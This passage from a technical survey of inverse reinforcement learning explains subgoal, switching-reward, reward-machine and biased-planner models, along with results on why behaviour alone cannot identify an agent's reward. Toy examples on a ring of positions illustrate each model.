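An agent with one favourite position on the ring would stop on reaching it, but would keep going if that position kept moving ahead of it. Michini and How built on this idea in *Bayesian nonparametric IRL* (2012), where each action serves a *subgoal*, an intermediate target state. The observer has to infer how many subgoals there were, where they were and which actions served each one. Šošić and colleagues describe, criticise and extend this approach in their 2018 paper.

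The reward for a subgoal g is a positive constant C in state g and 0 everywhere else. Given the subgoal, a soft planner chooses the action, with probability

π(a | s, g) ∝ exp(β Q*(s, a | g))

where Q* is the action value for an agent that heads optimally for g, and β is a confidence parameter like the one in Bayesian IRL. A clustering prior called the *Chinese restaurant process* gives the probability that observations share a subgoal. An observation joins an existing subgoal with probability proportional to the number of other observations there, or starts a new one with probability proportional to a constant α. The method is "nonparametric" in the sense that there is no fixed limit on the number of subgoals. Multiplying together the probabilities of the grouping, the subgoal locations and the actions tells the observer how well a complete explanation does, and a sampling algorithm finds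 explanations that do well.

A demonstrator on a ring of twelve positions, numbered clockwise, always steps clockwise. As on the smaller ring, a single state-dependent reward can do no better than guessing. A model with subgoals can instead have the agent head for 4 from positions 12, 1, 2 and 3, for 8 from positions 4 to 7, and for 12 from positions 8 to 11. With C = 1 and γ = 0.9, reaching a subgoal and staying there would be worth 10. At position 12, four steps short of its subgoal, the agent values a clockwise step at 6.56, staying at 5.90 and an anticlockwise step at 5.31. Clockwise is also the best action at every other position. When the agent reaches 4, its subgoal changes to 8, so it never stops.

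With β = 1, the formula gives the agent only a 55 per cent chance of going clockwise at position 12. Doubling C raises this to 74 per cent, although the task is no easier and the best action is the same. Šošić and colleagues object to this, and also show that the formula favours subgoals at the corners and edges of a grid, because an agent that bumps into a boundary spends more time there. They therefore rescale the action values in each state so that the best action scores 1 and the worst scores 0. On the ring, staying then scores 0.47 at every position. If the observer sets β so that the best action is 100 times as likely as the worst, the agent has a 91 per cent chance of going clockwise from any position, an 8 per cent chance of staying and a 1 per cent chance of going anticlockwise. The log loss is 0.09, compared with 1.10 for the best single state-dependent reward.

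The locations of the subgoals are much less certain than they appear from this fit. A subgoal can draw the agent clockwise only from the five positions before it, because from six steps away both directions are equally short. The observer therefore needs at least three subgoals to cover the ring, with no more than five steps between neighbours. Forty sets of three meet this condition, and all fit equally well, so positions 1, 6 and 11 explain the behaviour as well as 4, 8 and 12 do. Šošić and colleagues find similar uncertainty in a grid where the demonstrator walks round the end of a wall. Any target in a large area behind the wall could have caused the detour, and the inferred probability spreads over that area.

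Michini and How's clustering prior also leads to poor predictions in new states. Suppose the observer has no data from position 2. The prior depends only on how many observations each subgoal has, so it gives the three subgoals roughly equal weight. Subgoal 4 favours moving clockwise, subgoal 12 favours moving anticlockwise, and subgoal 8 is directly opposite and favours neither direction. The agent has never stepped anticlockwise, but even with rescaled action values, the prediction is 47 per cent clockwise, 47 per cent anticlockwise and 6 per cent staying.

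Šošić and colleagues replace this prior with one that depends on distance, either between states or in time. In the spatial version, every state has one subgoal. Each state links to itself or to another state, with nearby states more likely, and connected states share a subgoal. The distance from one state to another is the expected number of steps for an agent that heads there optimally. Adding a small constant to the link probabilities allows distant regions to share a subgoal. In the temporal version, the links connect observations instead of states, and observations close together in time are more likely to share a subgoal. The demonstrator can then act differently when it returns to a state, but it tends to keep each subgoal for a while.

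To predict an action with the spatial version, the observer draws many plausible groupings of the states. In each grouping, the actions recorded in the relevant group determine how probable each candidate subgoal is. The observer averages the soft planner's action probabilities over those candidates, and then over the groupings. Most groupings will link position 2 to its neighbours, so the prediction there is strongly clockwise. The observer doesn't have to choose one set of subgoals, which is useful when 40 sets fit equally well. The temporal version is less suited to forecasting, because it doesn't learn which subgoal follows which. Just after the record ends, it mostly predicts that the latest subgoal will continue.

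Either version could fit almost anything with enough subgoals. Šošić and colleagues note that one subgoal per state can reproduce any optimal policy. In the temporal version, one subgoal per observation would explain every slip as a new aim. The clustering prior discourages this. For example, in Michini and How's model with α = 1, a particular division of twelve observations into three groups of four has 216 times the prior probability of a separate group for each observation. The prior only penalises complexity, so enough data can still justify a large number of subgoals.

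Unlike an unrestricted state-action reward, subgoals rule out some behaviour altogether. Suppose the ring agent has a fourth action, a clockwise step that fails half the time. No subgoal makes this the best choice, because the reliable clockwise step gets the agent to any clockwise target sooner. If the agent regularly used the unreliable step, that would be evidence against the model, however many subgoals the observer added.

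### The robot-arm experiment

Šošić and colleagues tested both versions on recordings of a human demonstrator guiding a seven-joint KUKA robotic arm by hand. From the joint readings, they calculated the horizontal position of the arm's end five times a second. They divided the plane into a grid and treated each movement as a step in one of eight compass directions. They deliberately used a crude transition model, partly to test the method's robustness to modelling errors.

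In a task called "Cycle", the person moved the arm to several markers in turn and then back to the start. The task resembles the ring, and Šošić and colleagues say that IRL with a single state-dependent reward fails completely on it. From four recorded trajectories on a grid of 432 two-centimetre squares, the spatial version divided the plane into regions that matched the parts of the route and produced a smooth cyclic policy. Its action probabilities reflected its uncertainty in the middle of the loop, where the arm had not been.

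The researchers compared the temporal version with Michini and How's original on eight recordings. Some had paths that crossed a few times, and the hardest were long flower-like drawings with many overlapping strokes. They divided each recording into segments by hand and took the end of each segment as the true subgoal. At every recorded moment, they measured the distance between the true subgoal and the one each model inferred. In most recordings, the temporal version's median error was about one centimetre, the width of a grid square. Its errors were on average more than 70 per cent lower than the original's.

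This is good evidence that the method finds the targets a human annotator would pick, but weaker evidence about what the person guiding the arm had in mind. The labels put every subgoal at the end of a segment, and both models considered only positions the arm had visited, so the test can't show whether the method finds targets that a demonstrator never reaches. Errors are also larger than the median around the switches, where Šošić and colleagues concede that their labels are somewhat subjective. The 70 per cent combines the effect of rescaling the action values with that of the links in time, and the original model doesn't account for time. A method that cut the movements into segments without inferring any goals would have been a stronger baseline.

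Both versions also need a finite set of states and actions, and the observer has to solve a separate planning problem for every candidate subgoal. This becomes difficult when positions are continuous.

### Rewards that switch over time

An observer can allow rewards richer than a single target and limit how they change. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues moved toward this in 2011 by sorting whole trajectories into groups, each with its own reward. In 2015, Nguyen and colleagues let the reward change within a trajectory according to a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next reward depends only on the current one. Zhu and colleagues note that this method works only in "linearly solvable" environments, where planning reduces to linear equations.

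Neuroscientists are particularly interested in such models because an animal's goals may change as it becomes thirsty, full or tired. *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, 2022) introduced dynamic IRL. As Zhu and colleagues explain, the reward at any moment is a weighted sum of a few fixed "goal maps", each giving a value to every location. The weights drift in small random steps, so the reward changes smoothly.

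Without limits on the drift, an observer could fit any path by always putting the reward on the next location the agent visits. On the four-position ring, one goal map for each position would be enough to explain circling if the weights could change completely at every step. Dynamic IRL makes this explanation improbable by penalising large changes in the weights.

But an animal's goals may change abruptly. Jha, Geadah and Pillow (2024), in *Modeling Complex Animal Behavior with Latent State Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that the rewards inferred by dynamic IRL showed sudden switches even though that model assumed smooth drift. In their new model, the animal is always in one of a few internal states, each with its own map of state-dependent rewards, and switches between internal states follow a Markov chain. To fit the model, they start with provisional maps and switching probabilities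 and calculate how likely each internal state is at each moment. They then adjust the maps and probabilities to make the recorded behaviour more likely, and repeat both steps.

Two priors restrict this model, one favouring staying in the same internal state and the other favouring similar rewards at neighbouring locations. Jha and colleagues choose the number of maps by testing predictions on data left out of the fitting. In a simulated five-by-five grid with two true maps, they recovered both maps and the switching probabilities from 5,000 steps, and predictions on the held-out data were best with two maps. The ring's restriction on state-dependent rewards still applies within each internal state, so the model could not explain an agent that keeps circling while its internal state stays the same.

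In this model, the animal plans as though its current internal state will last, so when it is thirsty it makes no allowance for being tired later. Jha and colleagues consider this biologically plausible. However, the planner is optimal only in a limited sense, since an animal that could foresee changes in its internal state might do better.

Zhu and colleagues' *hierarchical inverse Q-learning* also uses a Markov chain, but it gives each of K "intentions" an unrestricted state-action reward. Such a reward can reproduce any policy that gives every action some probability, so the model makes the same predictions as one that switches between K tables of action probabilities and has no rewards. Only the number of intentions and the Markov chain limit what it can fit. Zhu and colleagues choose K partly by using the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes each extra parameter.

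In one of their simulations, an agent in a five-by-five grid heads for a goal but sometimes gives up and goes home, usually after running into a barrier. The new method predicted held-out behaviour better than dynamic IRL, even when both were limited to one intention. Zhu and colleagues think this is probably because their method solves for the reward exactly, whereas dynamic IRL estimates it. Another possible explanation is that a single state-action reward can reproduce the agent's average policy, which a single goal map generally can't.

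The word "intention" may mean little in their experiment with thirsty mice. Nine mice chose repeatedly between two spouts, only one of which gave water, and the researchers swapped the spouts once a mouse was choosing correctly often enough. Zhu and colleagues defined the state as the choices and outcomes of the last three trials, which gives 64 states and lets the reward depend on history. A three-trial history predicted held-out data best, and longer histories overfit. The information criterion supported either two or three intentions, and Zhu and colleagues chose three because that result made more biological sense.

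They call one intention "exploitation": the mouse stays with a spout that gave water and leaves one that didn't. In the "disengaged" intention, it stays after a success but chooses at random after a failure. In "exploration", it switches sides whatever happened last time. These are all rules for choosing a spout, and the model would have fitted a reward to any other rule just as easily. The timing of the side-switching is better evidence that the mice were exploring. This side-switching came mostly just after the researchers had swapped the spouts, and it was more common when the mouse had been exploiting consistently beforehand.

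*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) uses a related method that learns the policy first, through time-varying weights on a shared set of behavioural features, or motifs. It then recovers a time-varying state-action reward by subtracting a term for the discounted value of the next state. The shared motifs restrict the policies the model can represent, but the reward adds no further restriction because it is derived from the learned policy. The value term is tractable only for discrete states, so the paper examines rewards only in its discrete experiments.

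In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) add history to the switching model, since mice are known to base choices on their past rewards and decisions. Their method, SWIRL, is described by Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, as letting the chance of switching depend on the current state and the reward depend on a fixed number of recent states. This window has to be short because the number of possible histories grows quickly with its length. A maze with 127 locations has 16,129 possible histories of length two. A short window also limits overfitting. If the window were so long that no history occurred twice, the observer could tailor a reward to every moment in the record.

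Sheng and colleagues replace the fixed window with a small recurrent neural network, which processes the record step by step, keeps a running summary and outputs a weight for each intention. They tested it on a simulated agent whose frustration builds up. Each barrier the agent hits adds 0.15 to its chance of changing goal, up to 0.9, and the count restarts after a switch. A Markov chain over intentions cannot keep this count, but the network's advantage over hierarchical inverse Q-learning was still small. The error, measured as the gap between the recovered policy's value and the true one, was 2.40 for the network and 2.51 for hierarchical inverse Q-learning on the agent's goal-seeking policy, and 5.60 and 6.12 on its giving-up policy. Sheng and colleagues say that their method had the lowest error on both policies, but in their results table a method with only one reward had a lower error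 of 2.06 on the goal-seeking policy.

They also applied the method to BridgeData V2, a collection of recordings in which people operate a robot arm remotely. They grouped the camera images into 2,048 states and the movements into 32 actions. With four intentions, the model divided the recordings into phases they could name as approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it and idling. The average log loss on test data fell from 2.52 with one intention to 0.82 with six, and had not levelled off. They present the four-intention results because the segments became too short to interpret with five or more.

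The test scores are hard to trust as a reason to add intentions, because Sheng and colleagues describe the network's input at each step as including the action that the agent takes at that step. Ben, for example, flips a coin before every step on the ring, so no genuine forecast of his steps can be expected to beat a log loss of 0.69. But given one intention for each direction, the network could read Ben's direction from its input, select the matching intention and give the step a probability close to 1. If the test scores use the network's weights in the same way as the fitting procedure, they exaggerate how well the model predicts, and more intentions would make the exaggeration worse. Sheng and colleagues also did not use their penalties for rapid switching on the robot data.

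### Reward machines

In the Markov chain models, goals change with some probability at each step, and an observer who wants to know what triggers a change has to infer it afterwards. A *reward machine* specifies the trigger. It is an automaton with finitely many nodes that gives a reward, moves to another node, or both when certain events occur. The reward for an event depends on the current node.

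Modelling the guard who walks up and down a corridor takes a machine with two nodes. In the first node, arriving at the right-hand end gives a reward of 1 and moves the machine to the second node, where arriving at the left-hand end gives a reward of 1 and moves it back. A planner that knows both its position and the current node will walk back and forth indefinitely. Two nodes are also enough for Ann, who alternates between clockwise and anticlockwise laps of the ring, if the rewards can depend on actions. One node rewards clockwise steps, the other rewards anticlockwise steps, and the machine changes node whenever she arrives at North.

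A machine with three nodes can likewise reward the agent on the twelve-position ring for reaching 4, then 8, then 12, in a repeating cycle. The agent in a subgoal model plans as though its current target were the only one, whereas an agent with a reward machine can also take later targets into account. This matters whenever the best route to one target leaves the agent badly placed for the next. *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (2020) argues that many tasks have this form, since people naturally describe them as a series of subtasks or milestones, each with its own reward.

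Pairing each environment state with each node produces an ordinary Markov decision process. If the observer could see the nodes, they could run Ng and Russell's test on the pairs. In practice the nodes are hidden, so the observer must infer the machine's structure as well as its rewards.

A reward machine with enough nodes can fit any behaviour. With a separate node for every moment in the record, advancing one node at each step, it can reward the demonstrator for doing exactly what it did. If the rewards can depend freely on actions, even a one-node machine is too flexible, because it can copy a policy. A reward machine is therefore informative only if it has few nodes and the observer has some reason to choose its list of events before seeing how well they fit. Even then, different machines may produce the same behaviour. The 40 sets of subgoals on the twelve-position ring correspond to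 40 three-node machines, and an observer can't tell which is correct by watching an agent that circles with perfect regularity.

Some methods for learning reward machines require access to the rewards. The 2020 paper describes an active learner that performs experiments in the environment and observes the resulting rewards. It adapts Angluin's L*, a standard algorithm for identifying an automaton by querying it, and learns the correct reward function under mild assumptions. An observer doing IRL has only the behaviour. Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, extend Bayesian IRL to this case. They define a space of possible machines, add the history to the demonstrator's record and calculate how probable each machine is given the behaviour. To find the most probable machine, they use a modified form of simulated annealing,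 a search method that sometimes accepts a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) also infers a machine when the learner can see neither the rewards nor the nodes, but it assumes the policy is optimal.

Topper and colleagues report that their method performs well when it optimises the reward it inferred, and compares favourably with an earlier method that could learn only binary rewards. Neither result shows that the demonstrator tracks milestones and plans for them, because a guard who simply turns round at each wall would produce the same record as one who tracks and plans.

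## Keeping the reward and changing the planner

Someone who keeps walking past the office they are looking for may have the wrong floor plan, and we don't need a complicated reward to explain their route. Several research groups explain apparently unplanned behaviour by keeping the reward simple and giving the planner false beliefs, known biases or limited capacity.

### False beliefs about the environment

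Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, assume that the demonstrator is a soft planner with a mistaken transition model. The recorded data include what happened after each action but not what the demonstrator expected to happen, so Reddy and colleagues begin with tasks whose rewards they already know. They look for the one set of beliefs that makes the recorded actions most probable, given each task's reward. Their algorithm adjusts the beliefs and the action values together, and penalises action values that don't follow from the rewards and beliefs. An IRL method can then use the fitted beliefs in place of the true transition model to infer unknown rewards in new tasks.

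False beliefs can explain why an agent circles the four-position ring. If North has a reward of 1 and the agent believes that a clockwise step takes it to North from anywhere, while staying or stepping anticlockwise takes it to South, it will step clockwise forever. This requires the agent to learn nothing from experience, since three out of four steps don't take it to North. The method assumes that beliefs never change, so it allows this explanation.

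However, an observer could invent such beliefs for any behaviour and any reward that favours some position. Reddy and colleagues recognise that with only one task, the best-fitting belief may be that every action leads to the target. Their main remedy is to record several tasks. Suppose we ask the ring agent to go to each of the four positions, as four separate tasks, and it circles clockwise every time. With γ = 0.9, the discounted visits to the four positions always add up to 10, so an agent that expects an action to bring more visits to one position must expect it to bring fewer to another. Clockwise can therefore be optimal in all four tasks only if the agent believes that all three actions have the same effect, in which case its beliefs no longer explain why it goes clockwise.

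A second remedy is to allow only beliefs in which each action has an effect that some available action could produce. Reddy and colleagues tested both remedies on simulated users in a seven-by-seven grid who mixed up their controls. The algorithm recovered the users' beliefs more accurately when it had more tasks, and much more easily when the mix-up was the same everywhere than when it varied by location. But a uniform mix-up can't explain circling, because the agent would believe that it was always going clockwise, always going anticlockwise or always staying, and no reward on positions makes any of these strictly best everywhere.

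In the same grid, standard IRL with the true transition model inferred the wrong rewards from confused users, and IRL with the fitted beliefs inferred accurate ones. A method that estimated rewards and beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than fitting the beliefs first. The simulated users were soft planners with false beliefs, as the method assumes, so these results show only that it works when that assumption is true.

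The researchers also ran a study with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. The beliefs that best fit the players' actions described a slower game than the real one. The researchers then built an assistant that inferred where the player expected a key press to take the craft, and chose the action that would bring it closest to that point in the real game. Each person played 45 games with the assistant and 45 without. They landed significantly more often with it and crashed significantly less often (p < 0.0001 for both), and their average agreement with "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

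This shows that the fitted model is useful, but it is weaker evidence that the players had false beliefs. A player who understands the physics but reacts slowly might press the same keys as one who thinks the game is slow. The assistant also reduced the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, which would help both kinds of player. Reddy and colleagues mention the related possibility that people know the real physics but plan with a simplified version because it takes less effort.

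### Known biases and limited capacity

Other models build a specific bias into the planner. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward d steps away has the weight 1/(1 + kd), where k is a constant. With k = 1 and steps of a day, $100 today is worth more than $110 tomorrow, which counts for only $55. But $110 in 31 days is worth slightly more than $100 in 30 days. Someone who discounts like this will plan to wait for the $110, then change their mind on the thirtieth day. Ordinary discounting by γ never produces such a reversal, because each extra day reduces a reward by the same proportion.

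Evans and colleagues distinguish two kinds of agent with this bias. A *naive* agent thinks it will stick to its present plan. If it prefers a vegetarian café to a donut shop, it may take the shortest route to the café, pass the donut shop on the way and give in. A *sophisticated* agent foresees this and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. An ordinary soft-planner model with the same preferences could explain either route only as a series of mistakes.

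The observer assigns prior probabilities to the agent's preferences, beliefs, discount rate, noise level and type, and updates them from the recorded walks. In one example, the agent went to the donut shop twice and took the long way round to the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, while a model without the bias inferred a preference for donuts. The 0.59 would be higher if the observer's prior made noisy behaviour less likely.

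Evans and colleagues showed the same three walks to 50 people, and 54 per cent thought the agent preferred the café. With so few people, that is too close to half to show what most people would think. In another experiment, people who had already seen the agent choose the café twice rated temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of a new walk. A separate group, who had not seen those choices, favoured false beliefs about which shops were open, or ordinary preferences. Human judgement is an imperfect standard for inferred preferences, and Evans and colleagues call for alternatives.

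Time inconsistency does not help explain circling. Naive and sophisticated agents with rewards on positions also compare actions by the positions they lead to, so if staying is an option, circling still requires all positions to be equally valuable. This is true for any discount curve, as long as the agent looks equally far ahead from every position.

*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) gives a general framework for flawed planners. The planner has a recognition policy, which turns observations into internal states such as beliefs, and a decision policy, which turns internal states into actions. Either can be flawed. The observer fixes some of the planner's parameters as a standard of good decision-making and fits the rest to the behaviour. The observer then describes the behaviour by running the planner with the fitted parameters.

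Their worked example, *inverse bounded rational control*, assumes that the agent maximises

expected reward − α × (decision cost) − β × (specification cost) − η × (recognition cost)

Each cost measures how far the agent departs from a default way of acting, a default view of how the environment works, or a default belief about the current state. A high α, for instance, describes an agent that finds it hard to break with its usual way of acting. Jarrett and colleagues want these parameters to be informative in themselves. Once fitted, they might reveal whether a doctor is inflexible or over-optimistic, which a reward function doesn't. They favour models with few states, such as two to four stages of dementia, because doctors can understand and discuss beliefs about a few stages.

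If the ring agent's default is to step clockwise and departures from it are penalized heavily enough, the agent will circle under any reward. This could be a good model of a habit. But if the observer also infers the default from the record, the observer will attribute all the circling to the default rather than the reward.

### Why behaviour cannot separate the planner from the reward

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that this problem is general. It defines a planner as any function that takes a reward and returns a policy. For any policy and any reward, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward, because a planner can return the same policy for every reward.

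Three pairs of planner and reward fit an agent that always steps clockwise:

| Planner | Reward | What the agent apparently wants |
|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 1 for each clockwise step, 0 otherwise | To circle |
| Minimiser | −1 for each clockwise step, 0 otherwise | To stop circling |
| Indifferent planner, which always returns "clockwise" | 0 for everything | Nothing |

Any of these can be used to predict the agent's next step, but someone who wants to help the agent needs to know which is right, because the maximiser would want them to keep the ring clear and the minimiser would want them to block it. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result to show that, whatever the helper does, some reward that fits the behaviour makes the helper's loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

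The maximiser's reward copies the policy, which is always possible when the reward can be any function of state and action. The indifferent planner is a subintentional model written in intentional notation. It takes a reward as an input, but its predictions come entirely from a rule that specifies the action directly, so changing the reward has no effect on them. Writing a model as a planner and a reward therefore doesn't make it intentional in any useful sense.

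It is natural to reply that we should prefer the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a pair, and argue that this doesn't help:

1. Given any pair that fits, a short extra instruction ("run the planner on the reward") produces the policy. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Given the policy, a short extra instruction produces each of the three pairs in the table.
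3. All three are therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits.

Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also takes only a short instruction. So if a person's true reward and planner are simple, the opposite reward with the opposite planner is about equally simple.

How short these instructions are depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a reasonable one. They also argue, but don't prove, that the pair we would accept for a human is much more complex than the degenerate ones. An acceptable pair would have to specify, for instance, exactly how much an irrelevant number shifts what someone will pay for chocolate or wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and their answers vary with culture and even with the order of the questions. The sign reversal doesn't depend on the claim about complexity, so it is the more secure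 result.

Other measures of simplicity do no better. If we measure only the simplicity of the reward, the indifferent planner scores best, with a reward of zero. If we measure only the simplicity of the planner, the maximiser and the minimiser score well. Counting running time as well as program length doesn't rule out the degenerate pairs either.

Despite this argument, simplicity could still favour an account with planning in it if the agent really does plan. Suppose we know what such an agent does in thousands of different mazes. The shortest program for its policy probably contains its planner and its reward, and an "indifferent planner" built from that program would contain them too, under another name. But simplicity wouldn't settle which quantity to call the reward or whether the agent likes it. The shortest program for the circling agent, by contrast, is "step clockwise", which contains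 neither a planner nor a reward.

Assuming the demonstrator is optimal, watching it in enough environments removes most of the usual ambiguity about its reward. Without that assumption, watching it in more environments doesn't show whether it is maximising a reward or minimising the negated reward, because both produce the same behaviour in every environment.

Looking inside the agent might help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, a poker player with a strong hand, who decides to call Bob's bet. She may want to win the money and have calculated from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want Bob to win, to flatter him, and have concluded from his confident manner that his hand is better. The two rewards are opposites. If Alice were a computer program, we could see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she calls when they are good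 or when they are bad. But we would still have to know that a variable called "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning.

### Assumptions that narrow the choice

People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about rewards and rationality that they don't learn from observation. On the ring, assuming that agents don't work against their own rewards rules out the minimiser. Assuming that rewards belong to positions and not to actions rules out the maximiser's reward for clockwise steps. Neither assumption comes from the record, and someone who made both would be left with only the indifferent planner from the table. Ng and Russell's assumption of optimality is also normative, and very strong. Jarrett and colleagues want to fix only as much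 of the planner as the observer needs to draw any conclusion.

Recording several tasks works for Reddy and colleagues because they know each task's reward, or at least assume that players want what the instructions ask for. If a player enjoyed crashing, the algorithm would infer that they had strange beliefs about gravity. The same assumption explains why fitting beliefs first worked better than estimating beliefs and rewards together.

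In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner's biases from data instead of choosing them in advance. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes this as learning the planner and the reward in two separate steps, and reports that Shah and colleagues found significant practical difficulties. Armstrong and Mindermann describe what appears to be an early version, in which a flexible planner starts as noisily rational and then adapts to fit a systematically irrational agent. This starting point is a normative assumption, because starting with a planner that minimises reward could lead the method to infer the opposite reward. Jarrett and colleagues object that such methods need several environments, and that the learned planner is a neural network whose biases are hard to interpret.

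A partly correct planner can still be useful. According to Skalse and Abate, Chan and colleagues (2021) tested many biases from psychology and found that a wrong planner can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrink as the planner becomes more accurate.

### How wrong the inferred reward can be

Skalse and Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) establishes which mistakes about the planner are harmless. The observer has unlimited data and chooses a reward for which the assumed planner would produce the observed policy. The reward may depend on the state, the action and the next state. Skalse and Abate count the chosen reward as weakly correct if it has the same optimal policies as the true reward, and as strongly correct if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward.

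An observer who assumes optimality has no guarantee of either kind once that assumption is wrong. The soft planner from Bayesian IRL still gives a correct reward, in the weak sense, if the demonstrator takes every action at least occasionally and its most frequent actions are exactly the optimal ones. For example, a demonstrator that wants to be at North might go anticlockwise from East 40 per cent of the time, stay 35 per cent and go clockwise 25 per cent. These needn't be the frequencies that the soft planner would predict. But the condition fails for Evans and colleagues' example of someone who smokes every day and wishes they didn't. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value.

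In the strong sense, the soft planner tolerates only a wrong value of α, the parameter that sets how reliably the demonstrator chooses well. A wrong α only multiplies the reward by a positive constant, which doesn't change the ranking. Similarly, the soft planner with an entropy bonus tolerates only a wrong weight on the bonus.

None of these planners is robust to a wrong discount factor or transition model. Skalse and Abate at first expected a small error in either to lead to a reward similar to the true one, but their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), shows that this is not guaranteed. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when the orders are opposite. However small the error, the distance between the inferred reward and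 the true one can be at least 0.5, which they consider very large.

The ring shows how a small error in the discount factor can do so much damage. Suppose the demonstrator wants to be at North and has γ = 0.9, but the observer assumes 0.91. The observer infers a reward of 1 for being at North, plus −910 for every step that ends there and +1,000 for every step that begins there. With γ = 0.91, the 1,000 comes one step later and is worth 910, so it cancels the −910 and the inferred reward fits the behaviour perfectly. With the true γ of 0.9, the 1,000 is worth only 900, so the two terms add up to −10 for each visit to North. That outweighs the reward of 1 for being there, and an agent that followed the inferred reward would avoid North.

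An error in the transition model can cause a similar problem. Suppose the observer assumes that steps never fail. A penalty of 1,000 for a failed step then has no effect on the fit, but if one step in a hundred actually fails, the penalty averages 10 per step. An observer would risk this type of error with Lunar Lander players who have false beliefs about the physics, because planning with the correct physics would misrepresent how the players chose their actions.

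Few algorithms would infer such peculiar rewards, and the theorems concern the worst case. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of these results, as long as the restricted set still contains the true reward. Allowing only rewards on positions would exclude both examples, and a well-informed planner would then have no reason to circle.

Skalse and Abate also prove that small differences in the observed policy can correspond to very different rewards. Suppose two soft planners on the ring have α = 1, one with a reward of 0.001 on North and the other with −0.001. Their rewards rank all policies in opposite orders, but their action probabilities differ by at most about 0.05 percentage points, so an observer would need millions of steps to tell them apart. Confusing these two agents might not matter much, since they hardly care where they are. But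 the theorem also covers rewards of any fixed size, because large numbers in a reward can cancel out and leave only a faint preference.

If the assumed planner is soft, the inferred reward is close to the true one for every demonstrator of a given kind exactly when demonstrators of that kind act as the planner would with a slightly different reward. Acting almost as the planner would with their true reward isn't enough. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that for demonstrators who meet this kind of condition, such as people who are slightly mistaken about the objective of a task, the learned reward transfers to new environments about as well as their own slightly mistaken reward would, apart from the usual error from limited data. The result doesn't cover deterministic demonstrators, such as an agent that always steps clockwise.

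The 2026 paper *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* replaces the assumed planner with a declared limit on how much reward each demonstrator loses by acting suboptimally. The observer keeps every reward for which all the demonstrators stay within their limits. The paper bounds how far this set can be from the set that an optimal demonstrator would give, and one of the bounds depends on how close a mixture of the demonstrators comes to optimal behaviour. On the ring with γ = 0.9, a random starting position and a reward of 1 on North, a circling agent would earn 2.5 on average, when it could have earned about 9. The observer would keep this reward only if the declared limit were at least about 6.5. The observer can't infer that limit from the circling, because circling is also consistent with a constant reward, under which the agent loses nothing.

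## Modelling the behaviour without goals

An observer who only needs to predict the demonstrator's next action can fit a policy directly to the recorded behaviour, without modelling a reward or a planner. A subintentional model of this kind avoids the risk of ascribing the wrong goal. It still needs assumptions about which situations are alike and how much of the past matters, because no record covers every situation.

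### Behavioural cloning

Behavioural cloning treats the record as a set of examples, each pairing a description of the situation with the action the demonstrator took. A supervised learning method fits a function from situations to action probabilities, usually by minimising the log loss. The function can be anything from a table to a large neural network. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained two clones as baselines for their own method. (This is not the Jha behind the latent-state model of animal behaviour.) One clone was a recurrent network that saw images of agents moving around a grid. The other was a language model fine-tuned on text descriptions of a house paired with a household robot's next action.

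The method doesn't model where actions lead, so the observer can use it without a transition model, a discount factor or any knowledge of the demonstrator's goal. It does require observations of the actions, and Šošić and colleagues point out that getting these often means monitoring the demonstrator's controls directly, which is possible only under laboratory-like conditions.

A clone can do the task better than the demonstrator. If the demonstrator steps clockwise 98 per cent of the time and slips on the rest, a clone that always takes the most probable action will never slip. Šošić and colleagues note that models learned from demonstrations have outperformed the demonstrator in several experiments. A model meant to predict the demonstrator's behaviour, however, has to include the slips.

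When there is little data, what the clone does in unrecorded situations depends on the function the observer chose. Jha and colleagues call cloning data-hungry and brittle, because it tries to learn what an agent would do in every possible state and often overfits to the environment in the record. The problem gets worse when the clone runs on its own, for instance to predict 100 steps ahead. A clone that picks the wrong action once in 50 steps on average has an 87 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in those 100 steps. After a mistake, it may be in a state the demonstrator never reached, where it has no examples to follow.

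### Policy recognition

Šošić and colleagues also fit a policy without a reward, but their method keeps track of how uncertain the policy is, and it doesn't need to see the actions. In the simplest version, the demonstrator has a separate set of action probabilities for each state. The observer starts with a Dirichlet prior over each set, giving every action an imaginary count of α. If the demonstrator has visited a state N times and taken action j on n of those visits, the probability that it takes j next time is

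(n + α) / (N + kα)

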